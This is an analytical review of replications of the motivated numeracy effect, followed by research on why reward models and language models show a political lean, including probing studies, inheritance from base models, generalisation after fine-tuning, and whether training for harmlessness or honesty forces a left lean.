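| Right answer | Conservative Republicans | Liberal Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Suits their side | 21 (±16) | 32 (±20) |
| Goes against their side | 3 (±16) | 11 (±20) |

Numeracy helped both groups a lot when the right answer suited their side, but very little when it didn't. This fits identity-protective cognition and contradicts the prediction that skill would narrow the gap.

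However, the estimate is imprecise. The 20-point difference has a margin of error of 16 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 4 to 36. Only about half of the participants saw a gun table, and few were highly numerate (the average score was 3.7 out of 9). The experiment also covered only one political topic.

### Why skill would widen the gap

Kahan and colleagues explain the result by proposing that people check the numbers more carefully when their first impression is unwelcome. For example, a liberal might glance at a table and think it shows that a gun ban increased crime. Because that answer is unwelcome, they look again and, if they are good with numbers, see that the table actually favors the ban. If the glance instead wrongly suggests that the ban cut crime, they have no reason to look again, so they get the answer wrong however good they are with numbers.

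An invented example puts numbers on this. Suppose people check their first impression 80% of the time when it is unwelcome and 20% of the time when it is welcome. Numerate people who check find the right answer 90% of the time, and less numerate people who check find it 40% of the time. Anyone who doesn't check gets it wrong. The first impression always points the wrong way, so it is unwelcome exactly when the right answer is welcome. The gap between welcome and unwelcome right answers is therefore

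$$\text{gap} = s\,(c_u - c_w)$$

where s is the chance of success when checking, $c_u$ is the chance of checking an unwelcome first impression and $c_w$ is the chance of checking a welcome one. For numerate people, the gap is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54 points. For less numerate people, it is 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 points.

This also explains why less numerate people don't simply give their party's answer every time. If they did, they would have found the right answer as often as numerate people when it favored their party, and in the experiment they did not.

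### The argument over small samples

One of the first attempts to repeat the result led to a dispute about what counts as a replication. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found that people's politics affected how they read the data, but did not find that this effect was stronger among more numerate people. Brandt (2017), in *Key Insight*, a guest post on Kahan's website, replied that their study could hardly have detected such a difference. Its 66 participants were all students, who tend to differ less in numeracy than the general public, and only 1% of them were conservative.

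Sloman's defence was that each student solved several problems, which provided more data per person. But as Brandt points out, extra problems mainly help measure differences between problems. Comparing numerate with less numerate people, or liberals with conservatives, requires more people.

Kahan asked Ballarini and Sloman to withdraw the phrase "failed to replicate". *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, reproduces their emails. Ballarini agreed that they should have used another word, while Sloman stood by the claim. Gelman sided with Kahan and thought the new study might have been too noisy to learn much from.

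Kahan and Peters made a broader version of this argument in a 2017 paper. They said the effect appears only in a large sample that resembles the American public, and that small samples of easily recruited volunteers could miss it. They also reported replicating the original result with 1,596 people.

### What other attempts found

Later studies were larger, but many had their own problems. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, replaced the gun control data with data on whether a stricter border policy reduced or increased radicalization among immigrants. Their 746 participants, mostly British, interpreted the table differently depending on their worldview, but numerate people were not more divided than others.

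The researchers ran short of money before reaching their planned 1,600 participants, so they could have missed a moderate effect. Their numeracy test was easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, so it could not easily separate good reasoners from very good ones. All participants also spent about ten minutes researching a topic online before seeing the table, unlike those in the original study.

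Connor and colleagues report the ordinary bias toward one's own side, but they did not find that it grows with numeracy. They describe this as reproducing the "motivated numeracy effect", a name most other researchers reserve for the claim that the bias grows with numeracy. This wording can mislead readers who are counting successful replications.

Persson and colleagues repeated the test with nearly three times as many participants in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), and published their analysis plan beforehand. According to Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, the replication had 3,000 participants and did not find a general link between numeracy and political bias. That result is hard to dismiss on the grounds that the sample was too small.

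Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, counted ten earlier replication attempts by independent teams. Six failed, and three, including the one by Persson and colleagues, had mixed results. The only success was Nurse and Grant's Australian study, which used climate change as the topic.

That count leaves out some favourable studies. By 2020, Connor and colleagues had listed four successful replications: the one by Kahan and Peters, the Australian study, and two by other teams (Washburn and Skitka; Khanna and Sood). Washburn and Skitka studied 1,347 people and found the effect among both liberals and conservatives on several issues, including health care and nuclear power. So the record is more mixed than one success in ten suggests. The count also gives the study with 66 students the same weight as the one with 3,000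 people.

### The largest test on a representative sample

Stagnaro and colleagues designed their own study to answer the objection about samples. They recruited 2,355 people, about twice the original sample, from AmeriSpeak, a panel whose members are chosen at random from American households. Before they started, one of the original authors confirmed to them that the panel was representative enough.

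Each participant saw a table about one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes. The numbers were the same as in 2017. Participants gave the right answer 9.3 percentage points more often when it suited their political side (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 13.5). More numerate people were more accurate overall.

However, numeracy helped people just as much when the right answer went against their side. The slope linking numeracy to accuracy was 0.110 in those cases and 0.111 when the answer suited their side. A direct test found almost no effect of numeracy on the bias (estimate 0.002, P = 0.94).

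This result conflicts with the original one and doesn't merely fail to confirm it. In 2017, the gap grew by 20 points over four numeracy questions, or roughly 10 points per standard deviation of numeracy. If the 2023 slopes are also per standard deviation, as their size suggests, the same effect would have appeared as an estimate of about 0.10. The confidence interval runs from −0.04 to about 0.04. (The paper prints the upper end as 0.0043, apparently a slip for 0.043.)

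On gun control, the original topic, the pattern was reversed. People below the median for numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the answer suited their side, compared with 2 points for people above it. This difference was not statistically significant, and with roughly 470 people per topic it may be due to chance. Only taxation showed a pattern like the one from 2017, and that was not significant either.

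The equal slopes are also a problem for the selective-checking explanation. In the invented example, people checked unwelcome first impressions four times as often as welcome ones, so numeracy should have helped four times as much when the right answer was welcome. Another bias, where people who can't solve the table guess in their side's favour, would make the gap shrink as skill rises. The flat result could mean that the bias has little to do with numerical skill, or that these two processes roughly cancelled out.

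### Loyalty or prior belief?

A conservative who misreads a table about guns may be protecting a political identity, or may be relying on a prior belief that gun bans don't work. Conservatives are more likely to hold that belief, and people rely on such beliefs even when they have no wish to defend them. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued in 2021 that the original experiment can't separate these explanations. According to Stagnaro and colleagues' summary, they proposed that people who reason well might rely more on their prior beliefs about a topic without being any more loyal to their side.

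Reliance on prior belief can be reasonable when the evidence is hard to read. Suppose someone is 75% sure that a table about a gun ban will show that crime fell. They work through the numbers and get the opposite answer, but they know that they read such tables correctly only 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the table really shows a fall are

$$\frac{0.75}{0.25} \times \frac{0.4}{0.6} = 2$$

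or about 67%. They should therefore stick with "crime fell", even if they don't care about gun politics at all.

For someone who reads tables correctly 95% of the time, the same calculation gives only 14%, so they should accept what they found. In this example, the bias shrinks with skill. Explaining why it would grow requires a further assumption, such as that skilled people start with more confident beliefs. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (Glüer-Pagin and Spectre, 2024) suggests that numerate people may be better informed, which would give them firmer beliefs and more reason to doubt a source that contradicts them.

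The 2017 results gave an early hint that prior beliefs matter. With politics and numeracy held constant, people were 26 percentage points more likely to get the gun table right when it showed that crime had increased. Kahan and colleagues had not expected this, and suggested that many people of all political views already doubted that a ban would work.

When Stagnaro and colleagues accounted for people's prior beliefs, people were still 8 points more accurate when the right answer suited their side, and a further 6 points more accurate when it matched their prior belief. So prior belief doesn't seem to explain the whole bias, although a short survey may measure beliefs too crudely to be sure. Neither effect changed with numeracy, so the results don't support the proposal that skilled people rely more on their beliefs.

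Yu and Opfer studied 1,000 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and reached a different conclusion. In their planned analysis, they found no sign that numeracy increased political bias. In an unplanned analysis, they used people's prior attitude to the question in the table instead of their politics. The more numerate people were, the more their accuracy depended on whether the data agreed with that attitude. This was true even for skin cream, so Yu and Opfer concluded that people were protecting their beliefs rather than their political side.

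The data behind that conclusion are odd, though. On skin cream, participants were right 37% of the time when the table agreed with their prior attitude and 61% when it disagreed, the reverse of the usual bias. More than half thought a new skin cream would probably make rashes worse. Political views also correlated only weakly with views on gun control (r = 0.24), which is surprising for Americans in 2021. Some participants may have misread the questions or answered carelessly, so this is weak evidence that skilled people defend their beliefs.

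Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) argue in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* that a biased answer is a mistake even when it comes from prior belief, because participants were asked what the numbers show, not what is true in the world. They add that motivated reasoning probably shaped many of those beliefs, for example through people's choice of news sources. That is plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

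### Does the explanation involve motivated reasoning at all?

Kahan himself defines motivated reasoning narrowly, as unconsciously changing how much weight to give evidence to serve some goal other than finding the truth. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre concluded that the explanation of the 2017 result does not include this change in weighting.

They argue that when a first impression is unwelcome, numerate people do the arithmetic and get it right, just as they would with data about skin cream. Their political motive leads them to start the calculation but doesn't distort it. Less numerate people may be just as eager to check but make more mistakes. In the invented example, both groups check equally selectively, and the gap is wider among numerate people only because they are better at arithmetic.

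The people who stop at a welcome first impression are harder to explain. Some writers, including the philosopher Neil Levy, have suggested that skilled people recognize a threat to their worldview and stop reasoning carefully. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre reply that the unwelcome result isn't apparent from the table, so people would have to do the calculation to discover that there was anything to avoid.

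Many highly numerate people did the arithmetic for skin cream, where nothing threatened them, so the lack of a threat isn't enough to explain why people didn't calculate when the topic was guns. Something must have discouraged them, perhaps the fear of finding an answer they wouldn't like. But Glüer-Pagin and Spectre compare this to avoiding a news source, which is different from reading the news and misjudging it.

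This disagreement is partly about definitions. Psychologists define motivated reasoning in many ways, and a broader definition would surely include stopping whenever the answer is pleasant. Stopping there can also leave people with false beliefs that they could easily have corrected.

Glüer-Pagin and Spectre's narrower point still seems right. Kahan and colleagues treated the growth of bias with numeracy as evidence for identity-protective cognition over its rivals. But if selective checking plus ordinary arithmetic could also produce that growth, it would not show that people were distorting the evidence. They don't claim that this happened, only that the experiment can't rule it out, so their objection would stand even if the original result had replicated well.

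### The bias that remains

There is much stronger evidence for the basic bias than for its growth with skill. The bias appeared in the original experiment, the representative sample from 2023 and several European studies, but not in every study. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire and colleagues gave 1,114 Americans tables on COVID-19 topics such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no meaningful differences between Democrats and Republicans on any of them.

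The bias also depends on how hard the data are to read. In two experiments, Gustafsson and colleagues gave British participants a table about whether allowing more Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased or decreased support for Islamic extremism. They compared people who scored high and low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism, which covers attitudes such as support for strict law and order and traditional morality. Everyone tried the problem twice, and in the second experiment the table showed percentages on the second try.

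| Authoritarianism | Right answer | Correct at first | Correct with percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Extremism increased | 64% | 64% |
| High | Extremism decreased | 31% | 62% |
| Low | Extremism increased | 47% | 74% |
| Low | Extremism decreased | 66% | 87% |

The gap between the two answers fell from 33 points to 2 among people high in authoritarianism, but only from 19 points to 13 among those low in it. The groups were small, with about 170 people in total in the prayer-room comparison, and no control group tried the problem twice without help. But practice alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because in the first experiment the bias decreased only slightly on the second attempt, even though that attempt came with a written explanation of the calculation.

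Showing percentages removes the need to calculate, so people can no longer stop too early. It also makes the evidence clear enough to override a prior belief. The improvement fits both explanations and suggests that many people will accept an unwelcome result once they can see it plainly.

Highly numerate people seem to reason somewhat less accurately when the topic is political. In the first experiment, they were right 89% of the time on skin cream and 68% on prayer rooms, while less numerate participants did about equally badly on both. In the second, the highly numerate dropped less, from 85% to 75%. But when Gustafsson and colleagues tested for bias in the first experiment, numerate people were not significantly more biased toward their own side than others, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

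## How could a larger model take up more of the political structure of its training text?

A larger model could learn more precisely which political opinions go together in its training text, and a reward model built from it would inherit those associations. Training the reward model to favour one opinion, or even one kind of fact, could then raise its scores for the opinions that usually go with it. Experiments support two parts of this explanation: reward models inherit values from their base models, and training a language model on one political topic can change its answers on others. There is little evidence that either effect grows with model size, and nobody appears to have shown the whole process in a reward model.

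### From climate facts to labor unions

The proposed process has four steps:

1. Writers who accept that humans are warming the climate are also more likely than others to write favourably about labor unions, so the two opinions tend to appear together in text.
2. A model that predicts text better learns more of these associations, because a writer's view on one subject helps predict what they will say about another.
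3. Developers build a reward model from this base model, so its hidden states already contain the associations.
4. Training the reward model to score true climate statements above false ones also raises its scores for union-friendly statements.

The last step follows from how the scoring layer works, if the first three hold. When training shows the layer a true climate statement A and a false one B, the layer's weights change in proportion to the difference between the two hidden states, $h_A - h_B$. For a union-friendly statement C and a union-hostile statement D, the gap in scores then changes in proportion to

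$$(h_A - h_B)\cdot(h_C - h_D)$$

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers in the two lists and adding up the results. If the two differences have nothing in common, the result is zero and the climate training has no effect on unions.

Suppose the climate statements differ by 1 on an internal scale for scientific truth and by 0.2 on an internal left–right scale, while the union statements differ only by 0.2 on the left–right scale. The result is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If a larger model separates left from right three times as widely, both political differences become 0.6 and the result is 0.36. The effect on unions is nine times as large, although neither model saw a single training example about unions. (Real training usually changes the layers below as well, so this is a simplification.)

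But greater capability could also weaken the effect, because a larger model might be better at telling scientific truth apart from politics. If its climate statements differed by only 0.05 on the left–right scale, the result would be 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03, slightly less than in the small model. So under this explanation, the lean could grow with size but wouldn't have to.

This explanation also differs from the argument that small models fail to recognize which side a statement supports. Under that argument, the preference is fixed and becomes visible in larger models, whereas here training creates or strengthens the preference.

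### Politics in the training text

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in the training data of several open models. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used two language models to label samples from the training data of three model families. In The Pile, which was used to train the Pythia models, 4.46% of the sampled documents leaned left and 1.75% leaned right. The real imbalance may be greater, because the labelling models missed left-leaning documents more often than right-leaning ones in a check against human labels.

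The researchers also compared the documents' positions on eight policies, such as expanding the welfare state, with the models' answers to European voting-advice questions. The average correlation was 0.88, but Pythia's was 0.66 and not statistically significant, which they attribute to the model's many invalid answers. Each correlation is based on only eight policies, and none can show that the text caused the answers.

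These results are about lean, but the first step of the explanation is about constraint, the degree to which a writer's view on one issue predicts their views on others. A collection of text could contain more left-leaning than right-leaning documents on every issue without any constraint. Surveys find that people's opinions are linked in this way, especially among the well-informed, who probably write more about politics than most. Opinions therefore probably cluster in text too, but counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents doesn't measure how tightly they cluster.

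In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) examined how political bias in training text affects a model's leanings and its performance on downstream tasks. They found that models with different leanings may apply different standards to hate speech against different groups and to misinformation from different sources. They argued that subtle imbalances among ordinary opinions can cause this even when the text isn't toxic.

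The effect on such tasks may be modest, at least when the politics comes from a prompt. *Navigating the digital spectrum* found that assigning chat models a persona changed their estimated probability that a text was hateful by at most 0.13 standard deviations. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because changing the training text would be a stronger intervention than assigning a persona.

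### A left–right direction inside the model

Language models seem to have something like an internal left–right scale. Researchers look for one with a linear probe, a formula that predicts something about the text from a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. A reward model's scoring layer has the same form, so it could in principle use any political information that a linear probe can find in the final hidden state.

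In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) prompted three chat models to write a statement by each of 552 American politicians. They trained probes to predict each politician's place on a liberal–conservative scale derived from voting records. For politicians the probes had not seen, the best predictions had rank correlations of about 0.85 with the real positions. When the researchers shuffled the positions at random, the correlation was about 0.15.

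The models might have only memorized where each politician stands, so the researchers applied the same probes, without retraining, to 400 news outlets. The predictions still had rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80 with human ratings of the outlets' slant. Next, the researchers shifted the models' internal numbers along the direction the probes had found while the models wrote essays on nine issues. Shifting them to the right generally produced more conservative essays. The effect was strongest on immigration and abortion and weakest on topics such as free speech and trust in science. This is good evidence that the models learned a package of opinions as well as separate opinions on each issue, because a single direction affected essays on so many issues.

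A model can also hold more political information than its answers reveal. *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. When asked directly, the model named the author's party correctly for 64.4% of them. A probe reading the model's internal activations, given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, would rank them correctly about 94% of the time. The two figures measure different things, and many of the tweets have no political content, but the difference is large. The party signal was weak in the first few of the model's 32 layers, strong by layer 14 and still strong at the end, where a reward model's scoring layer would read it.

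A single left–right scale is still a simplification. A line from the average Democratic tweet to the average Republican one separated the parties much less well than the trained probe did, which suggests that partisanship involves more than one dimension. Pushing the model along the probe's direction also sometimes backfired. In one case, a push to the right made it argue against repealing Obamacare. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single axis can mix up different political concepts, so they examine several dimensions.

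In *The Neutral Mask* (2026), Tam had the base and chat versions of the same Llama model complete 84 sentences. The base version often took a side, but not always the same one. It called abortion access a right and Medicare for All a disaster. The chat version gave balanced answers, and its scores on the partisan scale covered less than a quarter of the range. Tam concludes that the later training disconnected the partisan structure from the model's writing without removing it. But the probe came from the chat version, so its readings of the base version are indirect.

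This matters for reward models because developers build them by discarding the layer that produces words, so a chatbot that writes in a balanced way could still become a reward model that scores statements by their politics. The base version's mixed opinions also suggest that a model can learn political structure without leaning consistently to one side. A consistent lean in the reward model would then have to come from something else, such as its training data.

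All the models in these probing experiments have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether the internal scale becomes sharper as models get larger. Kim and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to larger models.

The closest evidence on size is behavioural. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) gave models a few political questions with either left-wing or right-wing answers, then asked a new question from a set covering economic and personal freedom. A model that has learned which opinions go together should answer with the same political leaning. The larger and newer models usually did, particularly on economics, while the answers of smaller and older ones changed little or unpredictably.

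One would expect this if larger models had learned the political packages better, but the larger models were also newer, and the researchers ran the small ones in compressed form. Larger models may also be better at continuing any pattern, political or not. And when the researchers reversed the meaning of the test questions, most models' answers moved in unexpected directions, so some models may have been responding to the questions' format.

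### What reward models inherit

Christian and colleagues provide the best evidence that a reward model starts with values of its own. They examined ten leading public reward models, six built from Llama and four from Gemma. They asked for the best or worst thing in the world in 54 ways, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had the models score single words as answers. Psychologists had already sorted these words into "agency" words, such as freedom and success, which are about individual goals, and "communion" words, such as love and friendship, which are about relationships.

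When the question was about the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the worst thing. The effect sizes were 0.40 to 0.43. These differences are relative, because both families scored communion words highly. On average, the ten top-scoring answers included five communion words and no agency words in the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words in the Llama-based models.

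The same difference appeared in the base models' word probabilities, both before and after instruction tuning. The difference therefore began before reward model training, although these comparisons can't show which part of the original training produced it.

To see whether preference data would remove the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap was widest at the start, then narrowed and levelled off without closing. Using a second dataset, they varied the amount of data from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. More data narrowed the gap, and roughly 100,000 comparisons seemed necessary to overcome most of it.

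A reward model built from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, still differed from both of the others after training on the largest set. Another team still found a large gap between reward models built from Llama and Gemma after more than 630,000 comparisons, but that team had used a method designed to preserve more of the base model's abilities.

These experiments show that reward models can inherit moral values, which are not the same as party positions. In tests with the second word list, when the question was about the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Psychologists usually associate care and fairness with liberals, and authority, loyalty and sanctity more with conservatives, so each family favoured a mixture and neither was clearly to the left of the other. For authority,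 loyalty and sanctity, the pattern was the same when the question was about the worst thing, so some of the scores may reflect a tendency to score certain words highly whatever the question.

### Does the inherited difference grow with size?

The widening with size that Christian and colleagues found in chat models' word probabilities seems to be just what the explanation needs, but it depends on how they measured it. For a given answer, such as "Freedom", they calculated

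$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)(\ln q - \ln p)$$

where p is the Gemma model's probability of giving that answer and q is the Llama model's. A positive score means that Llama favours the word more. The researchers compared three Gemma models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, with seven Llama models, with 1 to 70 billion. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings. The gap grew with the size of the Gemma model whichever Llama model they used, and it grew with the size of the Llama model with one exception.

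This formula is very sensitive to how confident the models are. If one model gives a word a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.1, the score is 0.63, ignoring the sign. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.02, the score nearly triples to 1.75, although both models could still rank the possible answers in the same order as before. The gap would therefore grow with model size even if larger models were only more certain of the same first choices.

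The published scores suggest that this is a real problem. Here are the scores for comparisons with one Llama model, which has 3 billion parameters:

| Gemma model | "Freedom" | "Love" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 0.50 | −0.39 | 0.89 |
| 9 billion | 0.83 | −0.62 | 1.45 |
| 27 billion | 1.29 | −0.64 | 1.94 |

The Llama model is the same each time, so the changes must come from Gemma's probabilities. The score for "Love" hardly changed between 9 and 27 billion parameters, so nearly all of the growth came from "Freedom".

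Suppose the Llama model answers "Freedom" 40% of the time. If Gemma's probability for that word falls from 2% to 0.2% and then to 0.02%, the score rises from 0.63 to 1.07 and then to 1.52, even though Gemma almost never gives that answer in any of the three cases. The researchers weighted the formula by probability to keep words that neither model would use from dominating the score, but the weighting doesn't help when only one of the models would use the word.

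The growth could still be real, and comparing models after adjusting them to be equally confident would help test that. Even then, a widening gap between two families would be more like polarization than a political lean. Llama could move toward freedom and Gemma toward love as they grew, without either family moving left. The reward models the team trained had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, so the results can't show whether larger ones inherit more.

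### Training on one topic can shift others

Training a model on one narrow subject can change its opinions on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, trained two versions of GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions, one on left-leaning answers and the other on right-leaning ones. All the answers were in dry academic prose that didn't mention parties or politicians. A language model then rated both versions' answers about other topics, including criminal justice and the environment, on a political scale from 0 to 1.

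Training on left-leaning economics answers moved the model's other answers 0.168 to the left on average, and training on right-leaning ones moved them 0.186 to the right. Answers to neutral questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely changed. Training on musical taste also shifted the model's political answers. A preference for country music moved them to the right, although the training data contained no policy.

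This training apparently strengthened associations that the model had already learned, as the last step of the climate-and-unions explanation requires. When the researchers put five of the economics answers into the original model's prompt, its answers on other topics often moved the same way as after the training, but usually by less.

Some of those links may be superficial. After training on right-leaning economics, the model also became more likely to choose right over left, clockwise over counterclockwise and starboard over port. The original model chose the "right" option 47% of the time, the right-trained versions 54% or 55%, and the left-trained versions between 39% and 42%. An association between the different meanings of "right" could contribute to the political shift, along with any knowledge of which policies go together.

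The effect was also much weaker under some conditions. On a separate test based on survey questions, the trained models differed only slightly from the original. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary chatbot data, the left-leaning version kept about half its shift, and the right-leaning version still differed significantly on only two of ten topics. Reward models usually learn from large collections of mostly non-political comparisons, which could dilute the effect further.

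Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, moved only 0.09 to the left or 0.04 to the right after the same kind of training. If GPT-4.1 is much larger, its stronger shift would fit the idea that size increases the effect. But OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.1's size, and the two models also differ in their makers and training methods.

A model's political answers can change without following a political pattern. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), Terry trained one version of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to support teams from coastal areas and another to support southern teams, expecting the first to become more liberal and the second more conservative. Both gave more scattered answers to nine political questions than the original model, and the center of the answers sometimes moved. Scatter alone is weak evidence for the explanation,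 because training could disturb a model's opinions without moving them toward the side associated with the teams.

Both experiments changed what models write, and neither trained a reward model. The economics answers also took a political side, whereas the truth-trained Pythia models learned mostly from facts with no obvious politics. Those models could acquire a political lean this way only if true and false statements about films or biology differed at least slightly along the model's left–right scale. That is possible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

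Reward models sometimes have biases that lie along a single internal direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reduced biases about an answer's length, position and expressions of uncertainty by removing one or a few directions from the hidden state. The same method worked poorly on the tendency to reward agreement with the user. The paper didn't test political lean. If political lean lies mostly along one shared direction, removing that direction should reduce the lean on both climate and unions. If the model instead learned a separate association for each topic, removing the direction it uses for climate would leave most of the lean on unions.

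## Could the lean come from facts, or from the goals the models are trained for?

Facts and training goals could each account for part of the lean, but neither explains the whole trend. Larger reward models are better at recognizing correct answers, so a lean caused by accuracy should grow with size. However, the truth-trained Pythia models lean furthest left on labor unions, where few disputes have factual answers. Training goals and human judges could also push models left on such topics, but larger reward models seem to learn those goals and the judges' preferences only slightly better than smaller ones.

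A reward model could lean to one side without absorbing an ideology. If one side is right about more of the disputed facts, a model that can tell true statements from false ones will score that side's statements higher. The model will also lean to one side if developers reward qualities that are more common in that side's statements.

### Which political statements have factual answers?

The accuracy explanation only works for statements that can be true or false. Fulay and colleagues print nine sample pairs from TwinViews, and most of the statements are about what the government should do. Many of them also make a factual claim, though, usually as a reason for the policy. Here are the factual claims in eight of the pairs:

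| Topic | Factual claim on the left | Factual claim on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion | None | None |
| Paid family leave | None | None |
| Police reform | Policing suffers from systemic racism and excessive force | None |
| Public transportation | Affordable transit reduces congestion and pollution | None |
| Marriage and gender norms | None | Traditional norms keep society stable |
| Business regulation | More regulation protects consumers and the environment | Less regulation promotes innovation and growth |
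| Universal basic income | It would reduce inequality and provide security | It discourages work and creates dependency |
| Clean energy | Investment creates jobs | Subsidies distort the market and waste money |

Even when both sides make factual claims, the claims rarely contradict each other. Regulation could protect consumers and also slow growth, and clean-energy subsidies could create jobs and also distort the market. A model with all the relevant facts might score both sides' statements highly, because choosing between the policies depends on which effect matters more.

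If accuracy explains the lean, there should therefore be a gap on some pairs and none on others, such as those about abortion and family leave. The regressions by Fulay and colleagues can't test this directly because they group pairs by topic. But on LGBTQ+ rights, where the dispute is largely about values, the truth-trained models lean left by 0.124 points, more than twice their main effect of 0.050.

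### Climate, unions and taxes

Climate change should be the best case for the idea that the lean comes from facts, because the scientific evidence clearly supports the view that humans are warming the planet. The three public reward models lean strongly left on this topic, but they learned from general preferences, which mix accuracy with many other qualities.

The truth-trained models are a better test, and their results point the other way, with a gap of about 0.07 points on climate change and 0.23 on labor unions. Some questions about unions are factual, such as how they affect wages, but whether unions should have more power also depends on how much weight someone gives the interests of workers, employers and customers.

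One possible defence is that the researchers removed political examples before training, including those about the climate, so the models had less chance to learn the relevant facts. That could explain a small gap on climate change, but not a larger gap on unions.

Taxation is even harder to explain by accuracy, because the truth-trained models lean slightly right on it. The gap is only 0.03 points, but that is about three times its standard error if the regression used the standard coding. For accuracy to explain this lean, conservatives would have to be right more often about taxes. They may be right about some claims, but unless someone checks the statements independently, accuracy could be used to explain a lean in any direction.

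The result on taxation is also hard to explain by other single causes. A model that had learned a left-wing set of opinions, or whose training had rewarded concern for the poor, should favour higher taxes as well as stronger unions. The lean may have several causes, or the right-leaning tax statements may sound more appealing.

### Must a harmless and honest model lean left?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the common practice of training models to be helpful, harmless and honest makes a left lean unavoidable. Hagendorff argues that harmlessness and honesty overlap with left-wing values, so researchers who want to remove the lean are in effect arguing against those goals.

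Harmlessness usually means avoiding hate speech, harassment and content that excludes or demeans people. Developers also try to stop models from treating social groups unfairly. Hagendorff points out that progressives strongly support these aims. People across the political spectrum care about harm and fairness, but they disagree about what avoiding harm and being fair require. Someone who opposes abortion may think that it harms a child, while someone who supports abortion rights may think that a ban harms the woman. Some people think it's fair to tax the rich at a higher rate because they can afford it, while others think it's unfair because the rich earned the money. An instruction to be harmless and fair doesn't settle either dispute, so any lean would depend on how developers and judges interpret it.

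Hagendorff also cites research that links left-leaning governments to lower military spending, less inequality and better public health. If left-leaning policies reduce harm, a model trained to avoid harm should favour them. These links are mostly correlations, however, and reducing inequality is already a priority of the left. Harmlessness training also consists largely of refusing dangerous requests and avoiding abusive language, so a model wouldn't learn from it which governments lower mortality.

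Honesty is a more convincing explanation for the lean on some topics than on others. Denial of climate change and of vaccines' effectiveness is more common on the far right, so a truthful model will contradict that side more often. Hagendorff suggests that scientific consensus on climate and public health probably explains why the truth-trained models lean left. The models' results by topic don't fit this explanation well, because they show almost no gap on healthcare and a much smaller gap on climate change than on unions. Harmlessness can't explain the gap on unions either, because these models weren't trained for it.

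Finally, Hagendorff finds that the main training guidelines leave out loyalty, authority and sanctity, which conservatives tend to value more. *From Constitutions to Control* gives some support for this account of what the guidelines emphasise. It turned Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models into 329 scoring criteria, about 60% of which concerned avoiding harm or being helpful. But leaving out loyalty would make a model indifferent to it, not hostile. A left lean would follow only if the remaining values favour the left, which is the point in dispute.

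The same researchers also found evidence that the lean is not inevitable. They raised the reward for conservative arguments, lowered the reward for liberal ones by the same amount, and trained three models on the highest-scoring answers. All three moved right, even on topics outside the training data, while their harmfulness changed little. Two of them could match or exceed the full range of political lean among the existing models used for comparison.

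The models' politics weren't completely separate from their training goals, since a higher reward for helpfulness moved some models left. But that higher reward also made the models more harmful, so harmlessness can't explain this shift.

Meta has said it wants to remove a historical left lean from its Llama models, and Hagendorff describes xAI's Grok as an attempt to build an "anti-woke" alternative. Even so, *The Hidden Bias* (2025) placed every model it tested on the economic left and the libertarian side of the Political Compass. A left lean seems to be a common default, but not a necessary result of making a model harmless and honest.

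### What changed after feedback training

Hagendorff assumes that the lean enters mostly after a base model has learned to predict text. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence for this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, which compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with American survey respondents. They created OpinionQA, the collection of Pew questions that Elle later used for reward models, and an alignment score of the same kind as Elle's, in which 1 is a perfect match.

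| Model | Conservatives | Moderates | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ada, base | 0.810 | 0.822 | 0.798 |
| OpenAI davinci, base | 0.773 | 0.792 | 0.774 |
| OpenAI text-davinci-003, feedback-trained | 0.683 | 0.705 | 0.721 |
| AI21 j1-grande, base | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.786 |
| AI21 j1-grande-v2-beta, feedback-trained | 0.780 | 0.804 | 0.788 |

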